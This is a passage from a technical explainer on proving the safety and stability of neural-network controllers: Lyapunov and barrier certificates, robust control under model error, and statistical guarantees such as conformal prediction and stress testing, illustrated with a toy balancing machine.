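Much of the difficulty comes from continuous time, where the verifier must multiply the gradient of V by the velocity of the state. Linear bounds on products can be loose. If two quantities both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bound on their product is −1 at the point where both are zero, although the true product there is 0. Discrete-time conditions compare V at two states without using its gradient. The tutorial addresses loose bounds with certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. For the planar quadrotor, networks trained this way were five times faster to verify than those from counterexample-guided training.

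The certificate benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition also have at most six state variables. A policy can be good even when its certificate is invalid. The policy for the larger, 12-variable quadrotor seems to work well, and a million successful runs put its failure rate below about 3 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence, for starts sampled in the same way. However, longer searches still found states where V does not decrease. When Li and colleagues skipped the second stage on the smaller systems, every simulated run converged, but the search still found counterexamples to the Lyapunov conditions.

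### Docking a spacecraft in stages

Mandal and colleagues applied their combined certificate to a 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another one. The state has two position coordinates and two velocities, and the thrusters push with up to one newton in each direction. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre between the two spacecraft. No proof tool in the 2026 reachability competition could verify even the first 40 seconds of a similar docking problem.

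A policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with two layers of 16 units, docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the speed limit in only 30 per cent of them. A policy trained the same way with two layers of 32 units kept to the limit in 5 per cent. The researchers then trained a policy with two layers of 20 units together with a certificate with two layers of 30. They used Marabou, a complete verifier, to find counterexamples and to prove the final result.

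The basic method succeeded only once in 25 attempts of up to 12 hours each, and only for starting positions within one metre of the target in each coordinate. When the researchers fixed the value of V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, so that the network no longer had to learn it there, the method could certify starting positions up to three metres away. Attempts at four and five metres ran out of time.

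To cover more starting states, they built a chain of certificates. Once the first policy has a proved region around the target, the second policy only has to bring the spacecraft into that region. The second policy's proved region then becomes the goal for a third, and so on. A simple supervisor picks the policy for the starting state and switches to the next one whenever the spacecraft enters the next region. Five policies covered starting positions within 11 metres in each coordinate, and the whole process took about 5.7 hours.

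This is an advance on a problem that has been very hard for time-limited tools, but the competition's version of the problem differs from the one Mandal and colleagues solved. If the competition uses the same speed-limit formula, its most critical starting state is about 99 metres from the target. The competition's tools also had to analyse an existing policy, while Mandal and colleagues could change theirs until a proof succeeded.

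The certificate doesn't give a useful deadline for docking either. It requires V to fall by only 0.0000001 per step, so the proof allows up to ten million steps for every unit that V has to fall. In simulation, policies of similar size docked in about 50 to 60 steps on average. An engineer who needs a deadline would have to require a larger fall per step, which is harder to prove.

### Starting from a controller already proved safe

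An engineer can sometimes reuse a proof about which actions are safe instead of training a certificate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* does this in an aircraft example, using a method called VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and its proofs can cover an unlimited number of decisions.

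The reused proof is about a control envelope, which defines the allowed actions for each state. It shows that no allowed action takes the system out of some invariant set of safe states. A network that chooses an allowed action at every state in this set inherits the guarantee. The invariant set has the same role as a barrier certificate, but it comes from a mathematical analysis of the plant.

For the balancing machine, the set could be |x| ≤ 3.5, and the envelope could allow any push that keeps the next lean in this set. At a lean of 3.5, the push must be at least 0.7 towards upright. The network pushes by exactly that much, so it passes. The larger set |x| ≤ 5 also has a valid envelope, since the strongest push can hold the machine at 5. The network fails the check for this set at a lean of 4.9, where its push makes the next lean 5.18. The network from the earlier comparison whose push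 grows up to the limit of 1 would pass, without any new proof about the plant.

A more realistic envelope is for a car following another. It always permits full braking, but permits coasting or accelerating only when the distance and relative speed satisfy a formula. Depending on the network and settings, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove that the car never hits the one in front or list every region of counterexamples.

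The hardest test was a set of networks that give climb and descent advice to avoid collisions, each with 270 ReLU units. The analysis assumed that the other aircraft flies level and split the problem into eight cases according to the previous advice. In the two cases where the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the tool proved within about 20 minutes that the advice never leads to a collision from inside the invariant set. The other six cases were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one of them, an aircraft that was told to climb is then told to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

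Even the two positive results leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples in both cases when the other aircraft was also climbing or descending. In a separate test, a network that steered an airship through wind performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because of gusts that were unlikely to occur in a simulation.

VerSAILLE requires a suitable control envelope that someone has already proved safe. Such an envelope is most likely to exist for well-studied problems such as braking or keeping aircraft apart. Its developers say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

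### When the dynamics are random

Suppose the balancing machine's actuator fails at random, giving no push on one step in ten. Enough failures in a row would take any nonzero lean past 6, so no useful set is invariant and an ordinary barrier certificate cannot exist. A proof can still show that such a run of failures is unlikely.

A supermartingale certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside a chosen set, and does not rise on average in any step that starts inside the set. The probability that a run ever leaves the set is then at most the value of V at the start, however long the run lasts. This follows from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in the 1930s.

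Let the set be |x| < 3 and let V = x²/9. Near a lean of 3, where V is almost 1, the next lean is about 2.9 with probability 0.9 and about 3.6 with probability 0.1. The average next value of V is therefore slightly lower, at 0.985, and V falls by a larger percentage on average at smaller leans. From a lean of 1, the probability of ever leaving the set is therefore at most 1/9, or 11 per cent. The function V = x⁴/81 satisfies the same conditions and gives a much tighter bound of 1/81, or 1.2 per cent.

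The same idea can prove that a system reaches its goal. If V falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the state is in the goal, the system reaches the goal with probability 1. If V is a neural network, the verifier has to bound an average over all possible disturbances at every state, for example by dividing the range of disturbances into small cells. Each check therefore takes more computation.

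These guarantees also depend on the probabilities in the model. The calculation above assumes that failures are independent and occur in one step out of ten. If cold weather makes failures more frequent or clustered, the 1.2 per cent limit no longer applies.

### What certificates cost and what they can miss

Neural networks are still hard to verify when a long run is reduced to a single step. In discrete time, one query contains the policy, the dynamics and two copies of V, and the exponential worst case for ReLU networks still applies. The verifier also has to cover a whole region instead of a small set of starting states. In the reachability competition, one tool verified a cart-pole for ten seconds from a small starting set in less than four minutes, whereas the Lyapunov proof for a cart-pole took 21 hours. The comparison is rough because the systems and policies differ, but it gives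 an idea of the extra computation needed to cover many starting states and remove the time limit. Engineers can reduce this computation because they choose V, and can keep it small or train it to be easy to verify.

The proved region may also be much smaller than the true region of attraction. Suppose the balancing network pushed with full strength when the lean was negative, so that it recovered from every lean between −5 and 3.5. Because V = x² has the same value at x and −x, it would still certify only the leans between −3.5 and 3.5. That is 82 per cent of the true range, but the same loss in each of six dimensions would leave less than a third of the volume. A more flexible V helps, and Zubov's theorem shows that some function describes the whole region. But a network only approximates that function, and the verifier may have to shrink the region further to complete the proof.

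When a robot's foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, and continuous-time conditions based on velocities do not cover the jump. Discrete-time conditions do not require smooth dynamics, so they still apply if the model describes the impact correctly. But a four-footed robot has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground, and the proof must cover all of them and the changes between them.

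Switching between policies can make a system unstable even if each policy has its own certificate. Suppose one policy turns the state (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2x). Either policy on its own brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. If a supervisor alternates between them, the state can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2) to (4, 0) and keep growing. The spacecraft's chain of policies avoids this because it switches in only one direction, and only after the spacecraft has entered the region that the next policy's certificate covers.

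A policy may be safe even if nobody finds a certificate for it, because the training may have failed, the network for V may be too small, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. For the spacecraft, repeated attempts to certify starting positions four metres away failed, but the chain of certificates later reached 11 metres. To show that a policy is unsafe, an engineer needs a run that fails, like the run of the balancing machine from x = 4. Once such a run exists, no valid certificate can include its starting state.

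Like the earlier proofs, a certificate depends on the plant equation, and ordinary operating data may not determine that equation. Hu and colleagues assume that an engineer knows which terms appear in the equation and needs data only to find their coefficients. The balancing machine has two coefficients, the growth of the lean and the effect of the push. Two varied observations are enough to find them, such as one at x = 1 and one at x = 3. But inside the training range the push is always −0.7x, so the lean halves in every observation. A growth rate of 1.9 and a push with twice the effect would produce the same data. Even a much smaller error matters, because V = x² rises from x = 3 if the growth rate is actually 1.25, as it was with the heavier load.

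## Can robust control cover errors in the model of the system?

A certificate that holds for a growth rate of 1.2 may fail at 1.25, and Everett notes that the model an engineer designs with usually differs somewhat from the deployed system. Robust control addresses this by proving the property for a family of plants, called an uncertainty set. *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis* (2018) describes the task as finding a policy guaranteed to stabilise every model in a plausible set. The proof then covers changed dynamics, provided they stay within the set.

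Suppose the balancing machine's growth factor a may be anything from 1.1 to 1.3. At a = 1.3, the push of 0.7 cancels the growth at a lean of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. A start at x = 3, which the earlier certificate covered, moves to 3.2 in one step and then further away. A proof that holds for every a from 1.1 to 1.3 can therefore cover only leans below 2.33, two thirds of the range possible for a = 1.2 alone.

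The function V = x² provides that proof. When |x| is between 1 and 2.33, each step multiplies the lean by a − 0.7/|x|, which is less than 1 for every a up to 1.3. For smaller leans the multiplier is a − 0.7, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Because the argument applies to each step separately, it still holds if a changes from step to step.

Only the ends of the range needed checking, because the next lean depends linearly on a. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) describes the same shortcut for several uncertain parameters, where checking the corners of the set is enough. Ten parameters, each with its own range, give 1,024 corners.

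A wider set shrinks the region that the proof covers. If the set included a factor of 1.7, the threshold would drop to 1 and the proof would cover nothing outside the training range. A policy that pushed at full strength would have a higher threshold, 3.33 at a factor of 1.3.

### Errors known only by their size

A flexible joint or a slow motor makes the plant's next state depend on its past, in ways an engineer may be unable to write down. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, can still apply, because it requires only a limit on the size of the resulting model error. It treats the modelled loop and the model error as two systems that feed each other. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. If the product of the two gains is less than 1, the combined loop is stable.

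Near upright, the balancing machine follows

next x = 0.5x + w

where w is the effect of the model error. A constant w of 1 would produce a lean of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the modelled loop has a gain of 2. If w is never larger than δ times the lean, the product is 2δ, which is below 1 when δ < 0.5. The policy therefore tolerates any error smaller than 0.5, including any growth factor between 0.7 and 1.7. The error may also be nonlinear or depend on the last few leans. Each new lean is still at most 0.5 + δ times the largest recent one, so the leans shrink.

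This holds only while |x| ≤ 1, where the policy responds in proportion to the lean. The theorem can also be too conservative because it doesn't account for the direction of the error. If the actuator pushed twice as hard as modelled, the error would be 0.7x and the theorem would give no guarantee. Yet each step would multiply the lean by 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the machine would settle faster than modelled.

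### Treating the network itself as uncertain

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) describes an uncertain component more precisely than a gain does. It is a quadratic inequality relating the component's inputs and outputs, summed over time, that holds for every version of the component. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) uses such constraints for errors in the plant model and for the units of the network.

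The balancing policy shows how this works. Let w now stand for the lean clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so that the push is −0.7w. For |x| ≤ 3, w always lies between x/3 and x, and therefore

(w − x/3)(x − w) ≥ 0

From here on, the proof uses only this inequality and ignores everything else about the network. In one step, V = x² changes by (1.2x − 0.7w)² − x². Adding 1.4 times the left side of the inequality gives

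−0.027x² + 0.187xw − 0.91w²

which is negative unless x and w are both zero. Since the added term is never negative, V must fall. With other multipliers, the method works for any limit on |x| below 3.5, so nothing is lost in this example. The proof also covers every other policy that satisfies the inequality, such as the earlier network whose push grows up to the actuator's limit.

For larger networks, Yin and colleagues first bound each unit's input with intervals, then write one constraint per unit. They use a convex optimisation program to search for V and all the multipliers together. In their pendulum example, they treat the difference between an angle and its sine as an uncertainty. For angles up to 0.73 radians, this difference is between 0 and 0.087 times the angle, so they can model the nonlinear plant as a linear one with a small bounded error.

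Yin and colleagues' other example is a car travelling at 28 metres per second, with four state variables and a steering network of two 32-unit layers. The real steering may differ from the command by the output of any linear system with a gain of at most 0.1. They certified a region from which the car returns to its path despite any such error. Adding constraints that link each unit's outputs at successive steps made the region's volume about 1.9 times as large. They report this as a 3.4-fold increase in a determinant that is proportional to the square of the volume. The constraints also slow the analysis, because they add a state to it for every unit. The network was trained on curved roads, but the proof covers only a straight one.

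A quadratic constraint admits many functions that the network doesn't compute, so a proof can fail even when the real loop is stable. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own constraints. Engineers can reduce the problem by training the network to satisfy the stability test. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) adds a stability inequality of this kind to the objective for training a steering network by imitation. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) also trains controllers and certificates together, but leaves the extension to integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) for future work.

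### Disturbances that never stop

Wind or a rough floor keeps pushing a machine even when it is upright, so the machine may never converge to a point. A useful property is then robust invariance, which means that no allowed disturbance can take the state out of a given set. If the balancing machine is disturbed by up to 0.1 at every step, a lean of r can't grow as long as 1.2r − 0.7 + 0.1 ≤ r, or r ≤ 3. The safe range shrinks from 3.5 to 3, and the machine ends up within 0.2 of upright, because near zero the disturbances can't keep the lean above 0.1/(1 − 0.5). With disturbances above 0.5, no invariant range is left.

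Robust control can also treat errors in the observations as disturbances if the policy has a Lipschitz bound. A network is γ-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than γ times the change in its input. The balancing policy is 0.7-Lipschitz, so a sensor error of up to 0.5 changes the push by at most 0.35. The machine then settles within 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 of upright, which is where the machine with the miscalibrated sensor settled. But the calculation guarantees recovery only from leans up to 1.75, while the true limit is still 3.5. The guarantee falls short because a single Lipschitz bound doesn't account for the push staying at 0.7 at large leans, even when the sensor is slightly wrong.

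Designers can build the Lipschitz bound into a network, for example by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Wei and colleagues use such networks for both the policy and the Lyapunov function, and verify that the function decreases everywhere outside a small ball around the target for every allowed disturbance. The Lipschitz bound also limits how sharply the Lyapunov function can curve, which gives the verifier tighter bounds. The table shows how long verification took with the smallest networks.

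| System | State variables | New verifier, on a graphics processor | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 16 minutes, or over 1 hour |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | 107 s, or over 1 hour |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s | Over 4 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 minutes | Over 6 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | Over 12 hours |

α,β-CROWN completed this check only for the pendulum, in 4.4 seconds, and ran into numerical or internal errors on the rest. Halving the Lyapunov function's Lipschitz bound cut the arm's time to 5.1 hours, but a much smaller bound makes the network harder to train.

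On the pendulum, the certified region filled 72 per cent of the state space, compared with 23 per cent for a standard linear controller. Robustness did not reduce performance there, since the new policy used less control effort than the linear one and settled in 9.7 seconds instead of 11.4. However, Wei and colleagues chose the starting states from the edge of their own certified region, which may favour their policy. The disturbances were also small, at no more than 0.4 newton metres, while gravity exerts up to 9.8 and the motor up to 15.

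### Policies that are stable by construction

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't make a closed loop stable. For example, a policy that never applies any force has a constant of zero, but a machine that needs active balancing will fall under it. The policy's design has to take the plant into account to guarantee stability for every setting of the weights.

The Youla parameterisation starts from a simple controller that stabilises the model. At each step, it subtracts the predicted state or measurement from the real one, passes the difference through a second system, and adds the output to the controller's action. If the model is exact, the difference contains only outside disturbances, which the actions can't influence. The second system therefore creates no new feedback loop, so it can be any stable system.

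*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) uses a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) as the second system. A REN is a network with memory, built as a linear system in feedback with simple nonlinear units. Its weights can be written so that it is always contracting, meaning that two copies given the same inputs converge to the same behaviour whatever states they started in. Ordinary gradient training then can't produce an unstable policy. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) instead uses a projection step to keep the weights within the stabilising set.

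*React to Surprises* (2025) aims for policies whose stability doesn't depend on the reward, the training algorithm or the data. This is attractive for unfamiliar states because poor training data can make such a policy inefficient but not unstable.

If the model is wrong, the actions do influence the difference between predicted and real behaviour, so the small-gain condition applies again. Suppose the balancing machine's basic push is −0.7x and the second system has gain q. With a real growth factor of 1.3, the prediction is off by 0.1 times the previous lean. Each new lean is then at most 0.6 + 0.1q times the largest recent one, so stability is guaranteed if q < 4. With a factor of 1.5, q must be below 0.67. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025), which uses RENs to control fast flight, calls Lipschitz bounds essential for stability when the model and the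 real system differ. A tighter bound tolerates larger errors but leaves the network less freedom to react.

No method of constructing a policy can overcome an actuator's limits. Wang and Manchester's guarantee is global, but no policy can keep the balancing machine from falling once its lean exceeds 5. For an unstable plant with a limited actuator, the guarantee can hold only in a region where the actions stay within the limit.

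### Why an optimal policy can be fragile

A policy trained to perform extremely well is not necessarily robust, even when the system is linear. John Doyle showed this in 1978 for linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic and the controller sees only noisy measurements. The optimal controller has an exact formula. If a controller could measure the whole state in continuous time, the optimal one would stay stable with an actuator anywhere from half as strong as modelled to arbitrarily stronger. Doyle found that no stability margin is guaranteed when the controller must estimate the state.

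Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a two-state version of his example. The optimal controller is stable only if the actuator's strength is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the modelled value, so an actuator just 0.1 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. They then searched for a policy by reward alone, using gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy performed 8 per cent worse than the optimal controller and was stable at strengths between 0.963 and 1.011 times the modelled value. They computed the rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so sampling error did not cause the fragility.

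Doyle's result therefore carries over to reinforcement learning in that a high reward is no evidence of robustness, but it doesn't mean that every learned policy is fragile. On a model of a flexible aircraft, 25 searches found policies with costs 4 to 18 per cent above the optimum. The most fragile policy tolerated a change of about 1 per cent in actuator strength, and the most robust tolerated about 30 per cent.

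Adding noise to the motion during training made the margins in Doyle's example smaller. Randomly varying the actuator's strength by up to 40 per cent made them larger but worsened performance. This is domain randomisation applied to the part of the model where errors mattered. Venkataraman and Seiler offer it as an empirical remedy and do not prove that it works for every strength in the range.

An optimal controller can have a small margin for error even when it observes the whole state. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time example in which the margin for a stronger actuator is less than 2√σ, where σ is the penalty on control effort. With σ = 0.0001, an actuator 2 per cent too strong destabilises the system. The balancing machine is less delicate, but its margin also depends on this penalty. With no penalty on pushing, the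 optimal policy cancels the lean in one step and tolerates errors up to 1. With a very large penalty, the optimal loop factor is 1/1.2 = 0.83, which leaves a tolerance of 0.17.

Fragile problems also need more data. For a problem like Doyle's, Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on the extra cost of any fixed linear controller learned from recorded data. The bound is proportional to 1/(Nσ^1.5), where N is the number of recorded runs and σ is now both the effort penalty and the sensor noise. If σ is 100 times smaller, the learner needs about 1,000 times as many runs. Lee and colleagues call their example contrived, but similar sensitivity occurs in real systems that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. However, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that a controller designed for an estimated model stabilises the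 real plant if the estimate is close enough. How close it must be depends on the problem.

### Who chooses the uncertainty set?

All of these guarantees depend on a set of changes that somebody has to choose, and a new condition may lie outside it. If the growth factor rises to 1.35, a machine that starts at a lean of 2.2 falls, although the proof for factors up to 1.3 covered that lean. The set may also leave out a kind of change entirely. If the balancing policy receives each reading two steps late, the machine never settles and sways by about 1.5 to either side, even with a growth factor of exactly 1.2. A convergence proof that allowed only for errors in the growth factor would still be valid under its assumptions, but it wouldn't cover this delay.

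One reply is to fit the set to data. Suppose the effect of the push is known and an unknown disturbance of up to 0.05 acts at each step. One observed step from a lean of 0.5 determines the growth factor to within 0.1, while one from a lean of 2 determines it to within 0.025. If both estimates are centred on 1.2, the guaranteed range extends to a lean of 2.17 with the first observation and 2.89 with the second, allowing for the disturbance. The second observation lies outside the training range, which is why Lee and colleagues argue for experiments designed around the control task. But a fitted set describes the plant as it was during the experiment, so it won't cover a heavier load added later unless somebody tests that load or widens the set to allow for it.

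Another is to measure how much a change matters to the closed loop. Without control, a plant with a growth factor of 0.999 settles and one with a factor of 1.001 falls, yet almost any controller that stabilises one also stabilises the other. The gap metric, developed for linear systems, measures the distance between plants on a scale from 0 to 1, and plants like these are close together on it. A controller has a margin on the same scale and stabilises every plant within that distance of the model. In one standard version of the metric, the plants with factors of 1.2 and 1.3 are 0.09 apart, and the balancing policy's margin near upright is 0.40. The distance reaches 0.40 at a factor of 1.7, the same limit as before. The metric defines the set better than comparing equations does, but engineers still need to know something about the new plant to calculate its distance.

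Adaptive control changes the controller during operation, using an estimate of the plant from recent data. It can handle sets of possible plants that are too wide for any fixed linear controller. If a wiring fault might reverse the balancing machine's pushes, no fixed gain works in both cases, but an adaptive controller can apply a push, measure which way the machine moves and correct the sign of its gain. The proof then has to include the estimate in the state, and usually assumes that the plant's equation has the right form. In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulations that small unmodelled dynamics could destabilise adaptive controllers that had been proved stable for the ideal plant.

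Learning also takes time, and an unstable plant may fail before the controller has learned enough. If the balancing machine starts at a lean of 3, one full push in the wrong direction takes it to 4.6, and it can still recover. If it starts at 4.5, the same push takes it to 6.4, and it has fallen before the controller can use what it learned.

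## What do statistical guarantees say after the conditions change?

Statistical methods don't need the plant equation that proofs about the closed loop require. An engineer runs the system many times, counts the failures and calculates how high the true failure rate could be. The network can be any size, and the runs can use the machine itself or a simulator whose equations nobody has written down.

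### What clean trials can show

If a policy fails with probability p in each of N independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound is as easy to get for a quadrotor as for the balancing machine.

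Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 starting leans uniformly from −1 to 1. The machine recovers every time, so the bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A new owner then starts it at leans drawn uniformly from −4 to 4. It falls from every lean beyond 3.5 in either direction, so its true failure rate is now 12.5 per cent.

One way to correct the bound for the new starts is to add the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The result is a valid bound because the failure rate can't rise by more than this distance. Three quarters of the new starts lie outside the old range, so the distance is 0.75 and the new bound is 75.1 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

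Another correction is to give more weight to trials whose starts have become more common. Suppose the engineer had tested leans from −4 to 4, and half of the owner's starts lie beyond 3 in either direction. Only a quarter of the test starts did, so those trials get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 2/3. An eighth of the trials fail, all with a weight of 2, so the estimated failure rate is 25 per cent, which is correct. But if the test covered only −1 to 1, there are no failures to reweight. Drawing 23 starts from the wider range would have given a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

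### A margin for any predictor

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, attaches an error margin to the output of any predictor. Suppose a small random disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on the balancing machine at every step, and a model trained on leans up to 1 predicts that the next lean will be half the current one. The engineer runs the model on n held-out examples and sorts its errors by size. For a margin that should fail at most a fraction α of the time, the rule is

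margin C = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.1, C is the 90th smallest, which will be about 0.09. If the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90 per cent, however bad the predictor is.

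This probability is an average over possible sets of held-out examples. The true coverage varies from one set of 99 to another, around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The probability is also an average over inputs, so the misses may all occur in the states that matter most.

When the starts range from −4 to 4, the old and new examples are no longer exchangeable. At a lean of 3, the model predicts 1.5, while the real next lean is about 2.9. The margin of 0.09 covers only about 26 per cent of the outcomes.

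### Repairs for shifted data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted reweighting to conformal prediction. Let w(x) be the density of input x under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. For a new input x, each held-out error gets the share

w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

and the remaining share goes to an imaginary error of infinite size. The margin is the smallest C for which errors up to C make up at least 1 − α of the total. If 99 held-out inputs each have a weight of 1, the margin becomes infinite once the new input's weight exceeds 11.

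The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from wing sections, with a target of 90 per cent. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 per cent of outcomes before they changed the mix of inputs and 82.2 per cent after. With the exact weights, coverage rose to 90.8 per cent, although it varied more from one random split to another. In practice, users must know the weights or estimate them accurately from many new inputs. The relation between input and outcome must also stay the same, which rules out changed dynamics such as a heavier load. Finally, every new input must come from a region that the old distribution covered, which rules out the balancing machine's new starts.

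Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, protect against every shift up to a chosen size instead of one known shift. They measure the size by an f-divergence, the average under the old distribution of f(new density/old density) for some convex function f. The method first works out g(β), the lowest coverage that a set with coverage β could have after such a shift. It then picks a higher quantile τ of the held-out errors, so that g(τ) = 1 − α. For total variation, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives the simple form

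g(β) = max(0, β − r), so τ = 1 − α + r

where r is the largest shift allowed. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the margin is the 95th percentile of the errors instead of the 90th. If r exceeds α, no finite margin works, so a distance of 0.75 is far out of reach.

This repair can cover changes in dynamics and observations as well as states, but someone has to choose r. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible value from variation within the existing data, using a procedure they describe as heuristic. Guarding against every possible change also makes the margin wide. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) narrows the margin by treating a change in the inputs separately from a change in how outcomes depend on them.

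Adaptive conformal inference requires no knowledge of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the margin missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next margin. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ), however the data change. With α₁ = 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.005, this bound is 181/T, so it takes about 18,100 predictions to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target.

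The balancing machine falls from a lean of 4 in nine steps, but at this step size it would take 23 misses in a row before αₜ dropped below zero and the margin became infinite. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes successors that combine several step sizes to react faster. But any guarantee about a long-run average allows the misses to happen at the dangerous moments. The method also has to observe the true outcome after every prediction.

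*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a measurement of the new conditions instead of relying on time averages. Its planner steers a robot among moving agents such as pedestrians, and observes a quantity such as traffic density. A generative model then produces synthetic movements for that density, and the planner calibrates its margins on them. Each calibration run contributes its largest prediction error over all agents and times, with errors scaled for how hard each prediction is, so one margin covers the whole run. The planner widens this margin to allow for errors in the generative model. In a crowd simulator, the method produced fewer safety violations than margins calibrated only on the original conditions. The guarantee still requires a limit on the generative model's error, which is hard to justify for a density unlike any in its training data.

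### Choosing a design from samples

The 3/N bound assumes the engineer finalizes the policy before the trials. If the trial results influence the design, the calculation has to account for that.

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, applies to convex design problems. The engineer optimises a design to work in N sampled scenarios, and the theory bounds the probability that it fails in a new one. Suppose somebody measures the growth factor of 300 randomly chosen balancing machines and uses the largest value as the upper limit of an uncertainty set. With one adjustable number, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/N, so no more than 1 per cent of all such machines exceed that limit. With ten adjustable numbers, a standard formula gives about 2,600 scenarios for the same guarantee. A neural network has many more adjustable numbers in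 its weights, and training it is not a convex problem.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks too, if the policy is drawn at random from a distribution Q over policies. The engineer must choose a reference distribution P before seeing the N training environments. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ

expected cost ≤ average training cost + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)]/(2N)}

where KL measures how far training has moved Q from P. With 1,000 environments, a KL of 10 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.09. Researchers who use these bounds for robots often speak of generalising to new environments, but the new environments must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

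### Searching for rare failures

Random trials need many runs to measure how often rare failures happen. Suppose the balancing machine's starting leans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About 0.047 per cent of starts lie beyond ±3.5, and estimating that rate to within about 10 per cent of its value takes about 215,000 random runs. Importance sampling draws more of the dangerous starts and corrects for this by multiplying each failure by its true density divided by its density in the test. If the test draws leans uniformly from −6 to 6, about 1,000 runs give the same accuracy.

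The estimate depends heavily on the tails of the assumed distribution. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 makes the failure rate 0.35 per cent, almost eight times as high. For a real robot or car, these tails are hard to know. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers used importance sampling to assess a self-driving policy in simulation, but that an inaccurate model of real environments can bias the resulting guarantees.

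Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances at each step and earns a reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. Suppose normally distributed gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1 push the balancing machine, which starts at a lean of 3. A single gust of 0.6 would take it to 3.5 but is extremely rare. A series of gusts that starts at about 0.18, each a sixth weaker than the one before, has almost the same effect and is far more likely, though random testing would hardly ever produce either.

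A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the system is safe, because it may have got stuck or looked in the wrong place. If importance sampling tried only positive leans, it would miss half of the balancing machine's failures. Its estimate would be half the true rate, and nothing in the results would reveal the error. The 3/N bound doesn't apply to 10,000 search runs without a failure, because the runs are not independent draws from the conditions of use. As with KataGo, a new search may find failures that an earlier one missed.

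### Certifying an ensemble of safety filters

A safety filter replaces a policy's action when it looks dangerous. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) tested learned filters on a simulated road, where a car overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. The car's own controller did not account for the other vehicles, and it crashed or left the road in 46 per cent of 50 trials.

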